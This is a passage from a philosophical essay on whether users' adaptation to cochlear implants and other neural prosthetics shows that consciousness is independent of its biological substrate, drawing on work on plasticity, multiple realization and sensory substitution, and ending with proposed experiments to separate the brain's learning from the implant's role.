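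Epidemiologists face the same problem with diseases. Pearce and Greenland (2022), in *On the evolution of concepts*, give an example in which the background risk of lung cancer is 1 in 1,000. Smoking alone adds 9 cases per 1,000 and asbestos alone adds 4, so people exposed to both would have a risk of 14 per 1,000 if the effects added up. In the example, their risk is 35 per 1,000. The other 21 cases per 1,000 are not due to either exposure alone.

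The credit could be divided between adaptation and the device if their effects did not interact. Suppose that a year of practice had also taught the patient to lip-read, so that she scored 40% with the device off and 60% with it on. Adaptation would then add 30 points whether the device was on or off, the device would add 20, and the brain could fairly be said to have contributed more to her improvement.

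Researchers have also developed rules for dividing responsibility. *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework for cases in which the outcome has already happened and two factors may have contributed. A simpler and widely used rule, the Shapley value, averages each factor's effect over the orders in which the factors could be introduced. In the original table, the device adds 20 points if it comes first and 50 if second, an average of 35. Adaptation adds 0 if it comes first and 30 if second, an average of 15.

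Such a rule can help people split a bill or a compensation payment. It doesn't show what realizes an experience. The device receives 35 of the 50 points, or 70% of the credit, but that doesn't mean 70% of the patient's hearing takes place in the implant. A 70% share for the brain would be equally poor evidence that the brain realized the experience. The table shows what affects a word score, and a loudspeaker or a person who speaks more clearly could affect it too.

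### How far improvement should change anyone's mind

The critic could stop trying to divide the credit and argue only that improvement makes it more probable that the biological remainder alone realizes the user's experience. Call this hypothesis R, and let D be the hypothesis that the device is also part of what realizes it. How strongly an improvement supports R depends on how much more likely it was under R than under D.

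Improvement is very likely under both hypotheses. In each case a brain capable of learning receives an unfamiliar signal, and the user has every reason to make sense of it. It might be slightly less likely under D, because a device that never changes could keep some part of the experience fixed. For illustration, let the probability of improvement be 0.95 under R and 0.90 under D, and suppose that someone starts out thinking the two hypotheses equally likely. Bayes's rule then gives:

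P(R | improvement) = (0.95 × 0.5) ÷ (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.90 × 0.5) ≈ 0.51

The improvement raises the probability of R from 50% to about 51%. Someone who started at 20% would end up at about 21%. The figures are invented, but any two similar probabilities would give a similarly small shift.

After the first few patients improve, further improving patients add little evidence for R over D. R and D are general hypotheses about how implants relate to experience, and once it is clear that people can adapt to this kind of device, supporters of either hypothesis would expect the next patient to improve. Multiplying the same ratio over 50 improving patients would raise the probability of R from 50% to about 94%, but that calculation wrongly treats each patient as an independent test.

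The absence of improvement would also be weak evidence. Under the same invented numbers, it has a probability of 0.05 under R and 0.10 under D, so observing it in a user would lower the probability of R to about 33%. But the four Danish adults who had been deaf since before they learned language made little or no progress in six months, and their early deafness explains this much better than the hypothesis that their implants were part of the realizer of their hearing. Once an observer knows about the early deafness, a lack of progress is about equally likely under either hypothesis, so it barely changes the probability of R.

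These calculations do not imply that R and D are equally likely. The tests that compare causes with realizers already give some reason to favour R for present implants, and watching users improve adds almost nothing to that reason.

### If learning makes states conscious

The critic's best reply is that the distinction between learning and realizing is artificial, because learning is part of what makes a state conscious. The psychologist Axel Cleeremans proposed in *Consciousness* (2008) that a representation in the brain is conscious to a degree that depends on properties it acquires through learning, such as strength and stability. He went further in *The radical plasticity thesis* (2011) and argued that consciousness is something the brain learns to do.

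Cleeremans starts from the difference between being sensitive to something and being aware of it. A thermostat is sensitive to temperature, but it does not know that it is or care whether the room is hot or cold. A more sophisticated example is a neural network that Geoffrey Hinton described in 1986. Hinton trained it to complete statements about two families, such as "Maria is the wife of Roberto", and it developed internal representations of nationality, age and sex, although no one had labelled the people in these ways. For Cleeremans, this knowledge is in the network but not available *to* the network, which uses the knowledge to produce answers but cannot represent having it.

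The radical plasticity thesis holds that experience occurs if and only if a system "has learned about its own representations" in such a way that they have acquired value for it. The theory sets three requirements for consciousness. The representation must be strong, stable and distinct enough. Another part of the system, outside the chain that runs from input to response, must have learned to represent it. The system must also have learned to care about some of its states more than others. *Learning to be conscious*, by Cleeremans, Achoui and colleagues, retains the requirements that a system know and care about its own states.

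The thesis makes adaptation to implants look much more important. When the implant is first switched on, the pulses for "s" and "sh" may produce weak and overlapping representations. As the user practises, these become stronger and more distinct, and so more available to consciousness. Living tissue would then have built the conscious difference between the two sounds, instead of learning to use a difference the user already heard.

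The thesis may also explain why the women whose implants made voices sound too high eventually called the sound "normal". Cleeremans holds that with enough practice, a representation can guide behaviour automatically and awareness of it becomes optional. A listener might then notice the high pitch only when she attends to it. But familiarity explains the women's reports equally well, so they do not test the thesis.

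Hearing on the day an implant is activated doesn't refute the thesis either, because an adult who once heard normally has had many years to learn about her own auditory states. If the thesis is right, her ability to hear anything at all comes mainly from learning that happened before she had the implant, so the thesis is of limited use to the critic.

#### Past learning and present learning

Even if consciousness requires learning, the learning might cause the realizer without being part of it. On Cleeremans's own account, knowledge stored in the strengths of a network's connections is never directly conscious. It shapes patterns of activity, and only these patterns can become conscious. A year of practice could therefore build the connections that produce a user's present experience without being part of that experience.

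Suppose a brain with exactly the same connections and activity as the user's came into existence by chance. Read literally, the thesis implies that this duplicate is not conscious, because it has never learned anything. Someone who follows Chalmers would say that it has the same experiences as the user, because it has the same organisation. If that is right, learning matters only because it is how real brains come to be organised this way.

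Philosophers have had a similar dispute about vision and action. Alva Noë argued that visual experience depends on a person's dispositions to move. Prinz (2006) considered cases including inverting lenses and artificial vision, and replied that the relation between vision and action is causal, not constitutive. The critic of substrate independence needs some reason to think that learning is more than causally related to experience.

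Hoel (2025), in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, argues that a system must be learning while it is conscious. He bases this on how theories of consciousness can be tested. A scientist compares what a theory predicts from a system's inner workings with what the system's behaviour suggests about its experience. The scientist could then replace the system with a substitute that behaves identically but works differently, such as a table that lists a response for every input. If the theory's prediction changes, it conflicts with the unchanged behaviour, and Hoel counts the theory as false. If the prediction could never differ from what the behaviour suggests, the theory only restates the behaviour and is trivial.

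Learning offers a way to avoid this problem, because a fixed table cannot replace a system that responds differently to the same input after it has learned something. The learning has to be continual, since a fixed substitute could replace the system whenever learning stopped. If Hoel is right, the critic can argue that ongoing change in living tissue is part of every experience an implant user has, even after her scores have levelled off.

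This argument assumes that consciousness has a theory that scientists can test in this way. Hoel acknowledges the assumption, and a critic could reject it. He also presents continual learning as necessary for consciousness but not sufficient, so it would not by itself identify what realizes consciousness.

#### Living tissue or anything that learns?

If Cleeremans and Hoel are right that consciousness needs learning, this would favour systems that learn, whatever they are made of. Cleeremans's thesis is about information-processing systems in general, and he illustrates it with artificial networks. He imagines a camera that records the colours it has seen and comes to prefer some of them, and he treats this as a step towards having a self. Hoel explicitly avoids assuming that biology is special, and part of his argument relies on different physical systems being able to learn.

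Living tissue that did no learning of the relevant kind would not meet these conditions, while an artificial system that learned in the right way might. On this view, the biological remainder has an advantage over today's implants because it learns and they mostly do not, but an implant that could learn might reduce that advantage. The view also does not clearly exclude a fixed device from the realizer, because it requires the whole system to learn, and a system can learn while some of its parts stay the same. Hoel thinks the distribution of learning matters, since adding a small learning module to a fixed system would not necessarily make the whole conscious, but he does not say what follows for a fixed part inside a brain that learns.

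To get from learning to living tissue, the critic needs to show that only living tissue can learn in the required way. Seth provides some support in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, where he argues that brains have no sharp division between software and hardware, because their activity continually alters their physical structure and is closely tied to the chemistry that keeps the cells alive. Godfrey-Smith argues more specifically that nervous systems use chemical synapses because they are easier to modify than direct electrical connections. A brain whose cells communicated only through electrical connections might be very fast, but it could have trouble rewiring itself through experience.

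These are good reasons to think that learning in animals is closely tied to their biology, but weaker reasons to think that all learning has to be. Godfrey-Smith himself allows that a conscious artificial system might not need to be alive or made of the same materials as animals, though he thinks its hardware would have to be much more like a brain than today's computers are.

One of Seth's own examples shows that what a silicon chip does can also depend closely on its physical details. The researcher Adrian Thompson used a process modelled on evolution to configure programmable chips. Some of the resulting designs depended on where components lay in relation to the chip's power supply, and others on room temperature. It was hard to separate the designs' function from their hardware, although nothing in them was alive. This suggests that trial-and-error design can produce such dependence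 by itself.

Cleeremans's requirement of caring gives the critic a better argument. He says the system's behaviour has to be rooted in emotional motivation, such as the drive to survive, mate or find food, and he did not think any artificial system of the time met this condition. If only a living thing can have something at stake, then the radical plasticity thesis would favour living systems after all. But that argument would depend on what it takes to care about anything, and an implant user's improving word scores are not evidence about that.

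## Does adaptation show that experience is not tied to particular tissue?

A defender of substrate independence can also appeal to the falling pitch that some Hybrid users heard. The electrode kept stimulating roughly the same nerve cells, so those cells do not seem tied to one quality of experience. If tissue can change the experience it supports, and other tissue can take over when the usual tissue dies or loses its input, organisation seems to matter more than location or cell type.

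This is a version of a well-known argument in the philosophy of mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, Hilary Putnam argued that different physical kinds can realize the same kind of mental state, so the mental state cannot be identical to any one of them. Ned Block and Jerry Fodor used the brain's plasticity as evidence for his premise in 1972, according to *A framework for the study of multiple realizations* (2011), by the neuroscientists Morten Overgaard and Jesper Mogensen (not the Mogensen who replied to Chalmers). Strappini, Martelli and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical Evidence for Intraspecific Multiple Realization?*, note that many philosophers find multiple realization plausible before looking at any data. Whether human brains provide real examples is a harder question.

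Plasticity bears most directly on regional independence, the claim that the same kind of experience can occur in more than one part of the brain. Substrate independence is a stronger claim because it also covers non-biological parts.

### Dominance and deference

Hurley and Noë (2003), in *Neural Plasticity and Consciousness*, asked what people experience when a region of cortex starts to receive signals from an unusual source. They distinguished cortical dominance, in which the experience remains the kind normally associated with that region, from cortical deference, in which it changes to match the new source.

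Suppose that signals from the face begin to reach the part of the cortex that used to receive touch from the arm. If the person feels a touch on the arm, the cortex dominates. If the person feels only a touch on the face, it defers. Hurley and Noë's main examples include both outcomes:

| Case | New input | Region that receives it | Experience | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm amputation | Touch on the face | Arm area of touch cortex | Touch on the missing arm | Dominance |
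| Synaesthesia | Spoken words | Colour area of visual cortex | Colour | Dominance |
| Rewired ferrets | Light | Auditory cortex | Possibly sight | Deference |
| Braille readers blind from early life | Touch | Visual cortex | Touch | Deference |

In the most dramatic experiments, researchers operated on newborn ferrets so that nerves from the eye grew into the auditory thalamus, which relays signals to the auditory cortex. The auditory cortex then developed a map of the visual field, and some of its cells responded best to lines at a particular angle, as cells in the visual cortex do.

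To find out how the animals used these signals, the researchers rewired only one side of the brain. They trained the ferrets through the normal side to respond differently to light and sound, then showed them light that only the rewired side could process. The ferrets responded as they had learned to respond to light. However, Hurley and Noë report that Block doubts this shows what the animals experienced. A ferret might treat the signals as light while having an experience more like hearing, and it cannot describe the difference.

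The visual cortex can play a part in touch in blind people who read Braille. In people blind from early life, magnetic pulses over the visual cortex caused reading errors and made some readers miss dots or feel dots that were not there. The same pulses had no effect on touch in sighted people. Overgaard and Jesper Mogensen describe a later study in which such pulses made some blind readers feel touches on their fingers. Pulses over different places in the visual cortex produced touches on different fingers, and people who read Braille for more hours a day had more places that produced a touch.

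This is good evidence that activity in the visual cortex can cause a feeling of touch, but not that it realizes one. Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, point out that the effects of repeated magnetic pulses spread beyond the area they target. Activity may have spread from the visual cortex to the touch cortex, which produced the feeling. Makin and Krakauer also find it suspicious that pulses over the visual cortex disrupted Braille reading more than pulses over the hand area of the touch cortex. Pulses over the visual cortex also impair blind people's performance on word tasks, so some of the reading errors may have been language errors.

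### Why experience might follow the input

Hurley and Noë considered two simple explanations of why cortex defers in some cases and dominates in others, and found problems with both. The first is that cortex defers when the new input comes from another sense and dominates when it comes from the same sense. But in synaesthesia, the colour area seems to dominate input from hearing. The second is that cortex defers only if the change happens early in life. The Braille evidence partly fits this, since researchers found no touch-related activity in the visual cortex of people who lost their sight at 14 or 15 or later. But synaesthesia starts as early as people can remember, so an early start is not enough to make cortex defer. Hurley and Noë add that even a perfect correlation with age would not explain why early changes have this effect.

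Hurley and Noë's own explanation is that the quality of an experience depends on a person's practical grasp of how sensations change with movement. When someone walks towards an object, its image expands. Closing the eyes removes the image but does not affect a sound. If rerouted signals start to vary with movement as visual signals do, and the person learns this pattern by moving around, the experience should become visual. If the person is passive, or the new signals do not vary systematically with movement, the cortex should dominate. They call cortical activity in these latter cases "dangling".

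Much of this account is based on sensory substitution, in which a device presents information from one sense through another. In the 1960s, Paul Bach-y-Rita began equipping blind people with a camera connected to a grid of vibrators on the back or thigh. At first they felt only vibration. After practice, sometimes just a few minutes, they reported perceiving objects at a distance, some partly hidden behind others. They perceived objects this way only if they controlled the camera themselves. When it stood still or someone else moved it, they continued to feel vibrations on the skin.

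In this procedure, the skin's nerves still send signals to the touch cortex, but those signals now depend on distant objects instead of on things that press against the body. Hurley and Noë therefore extend the idea of deference to rerouting outside the nervous system. Cochlear implants and artificial hands also involve this kind of rerouting, because they change which events activate a given nerve. A Hybrid user shows deference if the pitch heard from an electrode falls towards its programmed frequency. The amputees who kept feeling contact with an artificial thumb as touch elsewhere on the hand show dominance.

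Those amputees are a problem for the sensorimotor explanation, because they moved the arm themselves and the new touches had a regular connection with their actions. Hurley and Noë could answer that the men may have watched the thumb too seldom to learn the pattern. That answer would save the theory, but it also shows how hard it is to predict how much practice, and what kind, should be enough.

#### Seeing through reversing goggles

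Goggles that swap left and right provide another test. At first the wearer's right hand appears on the left, and turning the head makes the world seem to swing about. James Taylor described a wearer who trained intensively and eventually saw things in their true positions again. The change depended on what he had practised. After a lot of cycling, he saw buildings on his left in their correct position, but the writing on their signs still looked reversed until he had practised reading.

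Charles Harris proposed instead that vision stays reversed and the felt position of the body changes to match it, so that the right hand comes to feel as if it is on the left. The reversed scene then becomes familiar and seems normal, as mirror writing does with practice.

Hurley and Noë reply that a wearer whose body sense alone had changed would still make mistakes, such as putting a wedding ring on the wrong hand. To explain successful behaviour, Harris has to say that the wearer is wrong about both where his hand is and how things look to him, and that these errors cancel out. Hurley and Noë predict that if the wearer can do everything he could before, his experience will be the same as before.

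Harris's idea of familiarity is at least realistic, since one woman called her implant's sound normal even though voices still sounded too high. But she could compare the implant with her other ear, whereas a fully adapted goggle wearer has no unaltered visual field to compare against. Hurley and Noë admit that their prediction would be hard to verify.

#### Does the brain stay the same?

In 2003 Hurley and Noë accepted that one brain region can have different neural properties at different times, and that experience may depend on those properties. They did not claim that experience could change while the brain stayed the same. Noë went further in a 2009 book, where he took the ferrets to show that experience can vary while the underlying neural activity does not. *Noë on Sur's Ferrets* (2010), a blog post, objects that rewiring changed the internal structure of the auditory cortex. This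 objection seems right, because the auditory cortex developed cells tuned to the angle of lines, and Makin and Krakauer note that its horizontal connections came to resemble those of the visual cortex.

### Do substitution devices extend the mind?

Even if cortex often defers, the tissue that adapts is still brain tissue. Sensory substitution would support a stronger conclusion if the camera and vibrators were part of what realizes the user's experience. Kiverstein and Farina argue that they can be in *Do Sensory Substitution Devices Extend the Conscious Mind?*

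Kiverstein and Farina begin by conceding a good deal to the philosopher Andy Clark. Clark is known for the extended mind hypothesis, according to which things outside the body can be parts of a person's mind, but he applies it only to unconscious states such as stored beliefs. He made two objections to using plasticity as evidence that consciousness extends too. The first is that patterns of movement and sensation may determine what an experience is about without being part of the machinery that produces it. The second is that a theory confined to the brain can appeal not only to where activity occurs but also to what regions do together, for example when they make information available for speech, memory and planning.

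Kiverstein and Farina accept both objections and draw on Clark's own distinction between using a tool and incorporating it. Researchers trained macaques to reach for food with a rake. After training, some neurons that had responded to things near the hand also responded to things near the tip of the rake. The brain seemed to treat the rake as part of the arm. Similarly, a trained user of a substitution device stops noticing the stimulation on the skin or tongue and attends to the objects that cause it. Kiverstein and Farina conclude that the person and device now form a single system, and that the substrate of the user's experience is partly technological.

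Chalmers objected in correspondence that the device plays the same role as an eye, and that since nobody counts the eyes as part of the neural basis of conscious vision, there is no reason to count the device. Kiverstein and Farina reply that the eyes may do more than Chalmers supposes, because the quality of the experience depends on the details of the equipment. The vibrating grid, for instance, conveys no colour and has very poor resolution.

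Chalmers has the stronger argument, because a cause can shape the details of an experience without being part of it, as a loudspeaker shapes what a listener hears. The evidence for incorporation also concerns changes in neurons, so it shows that the brain has learned to treat the tool as part of the body, but not that an experience takes place partly in the tool.

It is unclear whether users of these devices have a new kind of experience. When Malika Auvray and her colleagues trained sighted people to use a device that turns camera images into sound, the participants described their experiences in very different ways. One said it felt visual when he was locating an object and auditory when he was recognising its shape.

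Clark had another reason for locating consciousness inside the head. He argued that consciousness depends on very fast coordination between signals, and that the body passes slow signals to the brain but filters out fast ones. He allowed that future brain–machine interfaces might have enough capacity to change this. Today's cochlear implants, with their coarse signals, are far from the kind of connection he had in mind.

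### The same performance from a different process

Substitution devices also provide an apparent example of multiple realization within the brain. In one experiment, blind people and blindfolded sighted people learned to judge the orientation of a letter from a pattern of pulses on the tongue. Both groups learned about equally well, but only the blind group's visual cortex became active, so different tissue may have performed the same function in the two groups.

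Overgaard and Jesper Mogensen explain why this conclusion may be premature. They write mainly about recovery from brain injury, where a patient may regain an ability while new regions become active. *Context-sensitive computational mechanistic explanation in cognitive neuroscience* describes two accounts of such cases. Either another region has taken over the lost operation, or the patient has found another way to get the same result. Only the first would be an example of the same process occurring in two places.

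Jesper Mogensen and his colleagues tested how well rats with brain damage could find a platform hidden under water. In one group, they had cut a main connection of the hippocampus. In another, they had made the same cut and also removed the prefrontal cortex. Both groups were badly impaired at first, but they recovered at the same speed and eventually performed as well as healthy rats, so the prefrontal cortex appeared to make no difference.

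The researchers then changed the task to reveal how each group was solving it. The rats that still had a prefrontal cortex depended on it, and they seemed to know where the platform was. The rats without one had found the platform just as reliably in the ordinary task, but with a different strategy. They probably relied on the parietal cortex, and they seemed not to know where the platform was.

Whether two processes count as the same therefore depends on how finely someone describes them. Overgaard and Jesper Mogensen distinguish three levels, starting with the most general: whole domains, such as language or vision; specific abilities, such as recognising faces; and basic operations that contribute to many abilities. They think it fairly safe to say that different tissue can support the same domain, since people do regain language after severe injuries. They regard the question as open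 for specific abilities, and think it too early to say anything definite about basic operations.

Clinicians face the same choice when they define recovery. According to *How deep is your recovery?*, a patient who can eat unaided again has truly recovered at the level of daily activities. Under an older and stricter definition, the patient has recovered only if they eat the way a healthy person does.

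Overgaard and Jesper Mogensen propose similar levels for consciousness: whether a patient is conscious at all, whether she has visual or auditory experience, what she sees or hears, and how clear or intense it is. Comparisons get harder at the finer levels. People can easily tell two blues apart when shown one after the other, but they can hardly say whether a blue looks exactly as it did before a brain injury. An implant user who once had normal hearing may be sure that she hears again but be a poor judge of whether a violin sounds as it used to.

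#### Which differences count?

The philosophers Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro raise a similar doubt about the physical side of the comparison. In *On Multiple Realization*, a 2017 post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, they point out that one watch can have a slightly longer minute hand than another without keeping time in a different way. In their view, anyone who uses multiple realization to deny that mental states are brain states needs to explain which differences are relevant.

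Overgaard and Jesper Mogensen retell a fuller example from Shapiro's earlier work. One clockwork watch runs fast and another slow because their springs differ in length, but both have the same kind of mechanism, while a digital watch has a different kind. True multiple realization would require the clockwork and digital watches to keep time in exactly the same way despite their different mechanisms.

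William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale identified a related mistake. Researchers often describe mental states in less detail than brain states. They count any two people in pain as being in the same mental state, but treat any difference between their brains as a difference in kind. One mental state must then correspond to many brain states, but only because the two are described at different levels of detail.

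These points create a dilemma for the argument from plasticity. If the new tissue becomes organised like the old, as the ferrets' auditory cortex partly did, someone who identifies experiences with brain processes can say the same kind of brain process has moved. If the new tissue remains organised differently, it may carry out a different process, and the experience may differ in ways that nobody has checked. Overgaard and Jesper Mogensen suspect the second outcome is more likely in adults, because substances that stabilise the mature brain seem to stop it rebuilding lost circuits. A convincing example of multiple realization would need an experience that stayed the same in fine detail while the tissue differed in relevant ways. None of the cases discussed so far meets both conditions.

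### Does cortex take on new functions?

Makin and Krakauer doubt the evidence at a more basic level, arguing that the cortex does not reorganise in the sense that words such as "takeover" imply. By their definition, a reorganised region must receive a new input and perform a computation it does not perform in a typical brain, and both changes must matter for behaviour. They think no well-known case meets all these conditions, and that injury and sensory loss instead strengthen connections and abilities the region already had.

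Some apparent takeovers come from the way researchers draw maps. A common method assigns each spot in the cortex to whichever finger activates it most. In one experiment, researchers numbed a person's index finger with an injection and repeated the scan without it, and the neighbouring fingers appeared to have invaded its territory. But the researchers got much the same map when they reanalysed the scan from before the injection and left out the index finger. The neighbouring fingers had already been activating that area, but the original map didn't show this because the index finger activated it more.

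Makin and Krakauer accept that the ferrets' rewired auditory cortex guided behaviour, since the animals could no longer detect the light once researchers had destroyed that cortex. But auditory cortex already detects signals. The test did not require the ferrets to distinguish the angles of lines, supposedly the region's new function. The original researchers themselves suggested that the primary sensory areas perform similar operations on whatever input they receive.

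Studies of deaf cats support the same conclusion and are closer to the situation of people with implants. Cats deaf from birth are better than hearing cats at detecting movement and at locating things at the edge of their vision. When researchers cooled a part of the auditory cortex that normally helps locate sounds, the deaf cats lost their advantage in locating things by sight. That area seems to have kept its role in locating things, but with information from the eyes. Cooling the primary auditory cortex had no such effect. When deaf cats received cochlear implants as adults, another of the higher auditory areas responded to the implant about as well as it did in hearing cats. If vision had taken over that area, it should have responded less well.

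Phantom touch, which Hurley and Noë used as their main example of dominance, now looks doubtful. Scans of human amputees have not provided convincing evidence that signals from the face spread into the brain area that served the missing hand. When researchers added proper controls, amputees reported touches on the phantom hand no more often than on their intact hand, and no more often than people without amputations did. Suggestion may explain many of the earlier reports.

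There is better evidence that the hand area keeps its usual kind of experience. When researchers stimulated this area directly in a man paralyzed in all four limbs, he felt touches on a hand that had lost sensation. Kikkert, Kolasinski and colleagues (2016), in *Revealing the neural fingerprints of a missing hand*, found that separate areas for each finger persisted decades after amputation.

#### Body maps before and after amputation

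Most studies of amputees compare them with other people, so they cannot show whether an individual's cortical body map has changed. In *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation*, Schone, Maimon-Mor and colleagues (2025) instead scanned the same three adults twice before a planned amputation and several times afterwards. One was last scanned six months after surgery, another after a year and a half, and the third after five years. During the scans, they moved their fingers, or tried to move their phantom fingers, and pursed their lips.

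The maps of the hand and lips remained stable after amputation. The researchers trained a program to tell a person's fingers apart using brain activity recorded before the amputation, then tested it on attempts to move the phantom fingers at the last scan. The program was right about 90% of the time for two participants and 67% for the third, who had already had trouble moving the hand before surgery. Lip activity did not spread into the hand area. A separate group of 26 people, who had lost an arm 23.5 years earlier on average, had similar maps.

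The study had only three participants, all adults, and some analyses suggested that the activity for different fingers became slightly less distinct. Schone and colleagues note that other researchers have found remapping in children. They also mention the view that a region could keep its old map and still gain some new input. But their results count strongly against the idea that the face takes over the hand area in adults.

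#### Replies from research on blindness

The evidence from blindness fits Makin and Krakauer's account less well. They cite children born with cataracts who could see something immediately after surgery, as late as age 12, which suggests that other senses had not completely taken over the visual cortex. However, *Sound suppresses earliest visual cortical processing after sight recovery* notes that people who gain sight late typically have severe visual impairments, and that each week of delay in cataract surgery reduces how sharply they eventually see. Early blindness therefore leaves the brain with some of its capacity for vision, but without much of the rest.

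Other work suggests that the visual cortex gains new roles. In *The visual cortex in the blind but not the auditory cortex*, Duymuş, Verma and colleagues (2024) report that the visual cortex of blind people becomes a "multiple-demand" region, which responds to many kinds of difficult task. They did not find this in the auditory cortex of deaf people. *A unified model for cross-modal plasticity and skill acquisition* compares the changes in blind people to learning skills such as reading, many of which involve new specialised areas.

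Makin and Krakauer could answer that activity during a task does not show that a region performs a new computation or that the person's performance depends on it. It is fair to ask for evidence of both, but their position is difficult to refute because a general enough description, such as "detecting a signal" or "working out where something is", can make almost any new role look like an old one. *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness* therefore treats their position as part of a wider debate about what counts as reorganisation. On Makin and Krakauer's strict definition, many findings that other researchers call reorganisation are changes of degree.

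Makin and Krakauer's case is strongest for touch in adults and weaker for people who lost a sense early in life. Experience therefore seems to be independent of particular brain regions only within limits. Some regions can help process unusual inputs, especially if they already perform a suitable operation and the change comes early, but there is little evidence that every piece of cortex can support every kind of experience.

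### From other neurons to other materials

Even if much better evidence showed that early-blind readers have ordinary experiences of touch in their visual cortex, that tissue would still consist of living neurons that communicate through chemical synapses, use much the same molecules as the rest of the brain and share its blood supply. Defenders of substrate dependence think these features may be necessary for consciousness, and they are the same in every case of plasticity described here.

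Adaptation can show that an experience does not depend on one particular region of cortex, but not whether experience could occur without biological tissue. Comparing one region with another varies the location and some of the wiring, while the biological material stays the same.

Plasticity gives some reason to take substrate independence seriously, but not much. A defender might argue that location once looked essential to experience and turned out to matter less than the connections, so material may turn out to matter less too. But location and material are different kinds of property. Two regions of cortex can exchange roles, to the extent that they can, because they are so similar in other respects. Makin and Krakauer explain the ferret results this way, and ask whether the result would have been the same if the signals from the eye had gone to the prefrontal cortex, which is organised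 differently. If success depends on that similarity, it is poor evidence of what would happen with silicon.

Makin and Krakauer's findings do not support substrate dependence either. Makin and Krakauer hold that what a region does depends on its structure, including its connections and the arrangement of its cells. A functionalist can agree, and add that an artificial part with the same structure at the relevant level of detail would perform the same function. Studies of living cortex cannot show whether such a part is possible or whether experience would accompany it.

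Plasticity counts against one crude form of substrate dependence, which holds that each piece of sensory tissue has its own fixed quality, so that a given group of cells could only ever produce a certain pitch. The large pitch shifts in Hybrid users are evidence against this view whether the change took place in the brainstem or in the cortex. But someone who thinks consciousness requires living tissue doesn't have to hold this view, because she can accept that neurons can change what they help a person hear and still doubt that anything other than neurons could produce conscious hearing.

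## Experiments that would separate the implant's part from the brain's

An implant user can improve because the brain learns or because the ear and the device change. An experiment can separate these explanations by allowing one kind of change and preventing the other. Researchers have already done parts of several such experiments, mostly in animals.

### Stopping the brain from learning

The most direct method is to give two groups of deafened animals the same implant, settings and training, but silence part of the auditory cortex in one group during every session. If learning in that part of the cortex produces the improvement, the silenced group should stay near its initial scores. If changes around the electrodes produce it, both groups should improve equally. Ferrets adapted slowly to an earplug while their cortex was silenced, which suggests that the method can work.

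A treatment strong enough to stop learning may also disturb hearing, so researchers would need to silence the same cells in animals that had already learned and check that their scores did not fall. Even then, the brainstem might keep learning while the cortex was silent, so improvement in the silenced group would not prove that the brain had stayed the same.

In people, it is easier to test before much learning can occur, as audiologists do when they first turn on the implant. This comes close to measuring E(1, B(0)), the score with the device on and a brain that has not adapted to it. But a speech test takes several minutes, which is long enough for some fast learning, and deafness has usually changed the brain already.

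### Giving the brain a familiar signal

An implant that closely reproduced the nerve's natural firing would leave the brain little to learn. Researchers could record from an animal's auditory nerve before deafening it, then compare an implant that copies the recorded patterns accurately with one that copies them coarsely. If the brain learns to compensate for unfamiliar signals, animals with the more accurate implant should score higher at first and improve less. If most improvement comes from increases in the implant's current, the two groups should improve about equally.

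But an animal that starts at 80% can gain at most 20 points, so a small gain might only reflect the limits of the test. Making the task harder for the better group until both groups start at 50% would reduce this problem.

It is also hard to know when a copy is close enough. One check is whether a decoder trained on one kind of signal, natural or artificial, can read the same events from the other. Hight and colleagues found almost no such transfer with a cochlear implant in rats. Albrecht and colleagues found that optical implants in gerbils produced more distinct activity than electrical ones, but this does not show that the activity was closer to natural.

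### Letting the device learn

Most visual implants send predetermined patterns of stimulation, regardless of how the brain responds. UCSB's *AI Closed the Loop on a Vision Implant* describes a system that used deep learning to adapt the stimulation to the cortical responses of one blind participant. In principle, a device like this could do much of the adapting that the brain would otherwise have to do.

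To separate the implant's contribution from the brain's, researchers could let the device adjust itself for a month and then briefly return it to its original program. Suppose a participant identified 30% of shapes on the first day and 60% with the adjusted program a month later. If the participant now scored 32% with the original program, nearly all the improvement would depend on the new program. If the score was 50%, much of the improvement would come from changes in the participant's brain or in the contact between the electrodes and the tissue. Carlyon and colleagues used similar reasoning when they retested cochlear implant users at the currents used on activation day.

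The main weakness of using an adapting device is that its signal to the brain keeps changing, which could itself cause plasticity. The device also needs a target to adapt toward. If the target is a certain pattern of activity in the visual cortex, the device may produce that pattern without making the participant's experience any more like ordinary sight.

### Changing the code after the brain has adapted

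A user who has spent a year with one way of assigning frequencies to electrodes could switch to another. A sudden fall in word scores would suggest that her brain had learned the old code, but the new code might simply be worse. Two groups that practise different codes can solve this problem. Let A₁ and B₁ be the scores of the group that practised code A when tested with codes A and B, and let A₂ and B₂ be the scores of the group that practised code B. Then:

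benefit of practice with a code = ½ × [(A₁ − B₁) + (B₂ − A₂)]

advantage of code A itself = ½ × [(A₁ − B₁) − (B₂ − A₂)]

Suppose the first group scores 60% with code A and 35% with code B, and the second scores 30% with A and 50% with B. Practice with a code then raises scores by 22.5 points on average, and code A is better by only 2.5. Changes around the electrodes could not easily explain the 22.5 points, because each group does better with the code it practised.

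A benefit of zero would be harder to interpret, because it could mean either that the brain had learned nothing or that it had learned general skills, such as using context, that work equally well with both codes. The tests have to be short, because people begin to learn the new code as soon as they hear it.

Restoring the biological input would be more revealing. In principle, researchers could silence an animal's hair cells with a reversible drug, train the animal with an implant and then let the drug wear off. If the brain had replaced its old code with the implant's, natural hearing would be poor at first. If natural hearing returned at once, the brain might have learned the implant's code alongside its old one, or it might not have changed at all.

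### Comparing with a living replacement

New biological parts can also require relearning, so researchers could compare them with implants. They could give some deafened animals an implant and others new hair cells, making sure that both distort the nerve's signals to a similar degree. Both groups should improve at about the same rate if the improvement comes from the brain's learning, but only the implant group should improve if it comes from refitting and stronger current.

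In at least one human case, a biological repair to the eye required adjustment and did not give the patient an ordinary sighted life. Glannon (2021), in *Ethical and social aspects of neural prosthetics*, recounts the psychologist Richard Gregory's description of a man who had been blind from a very early age and received corneal transplants in 1959, when he was 52. He could then identify objects and move around more easily, and at first he seemed to adjust well, but he soon became dispirited. The comparison with implants is loose because a cornea lets light into the eye and does not send signals to the brain, and because the man had missed decades of visual experience.

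A proper comparison would be difficult because living cells grow and form connections after a transplant. If the animals with new hair cells improved, some of the improvement might come from the graft rather than from the rest of the nervous system.

### Why the ear and eye are too far from experience

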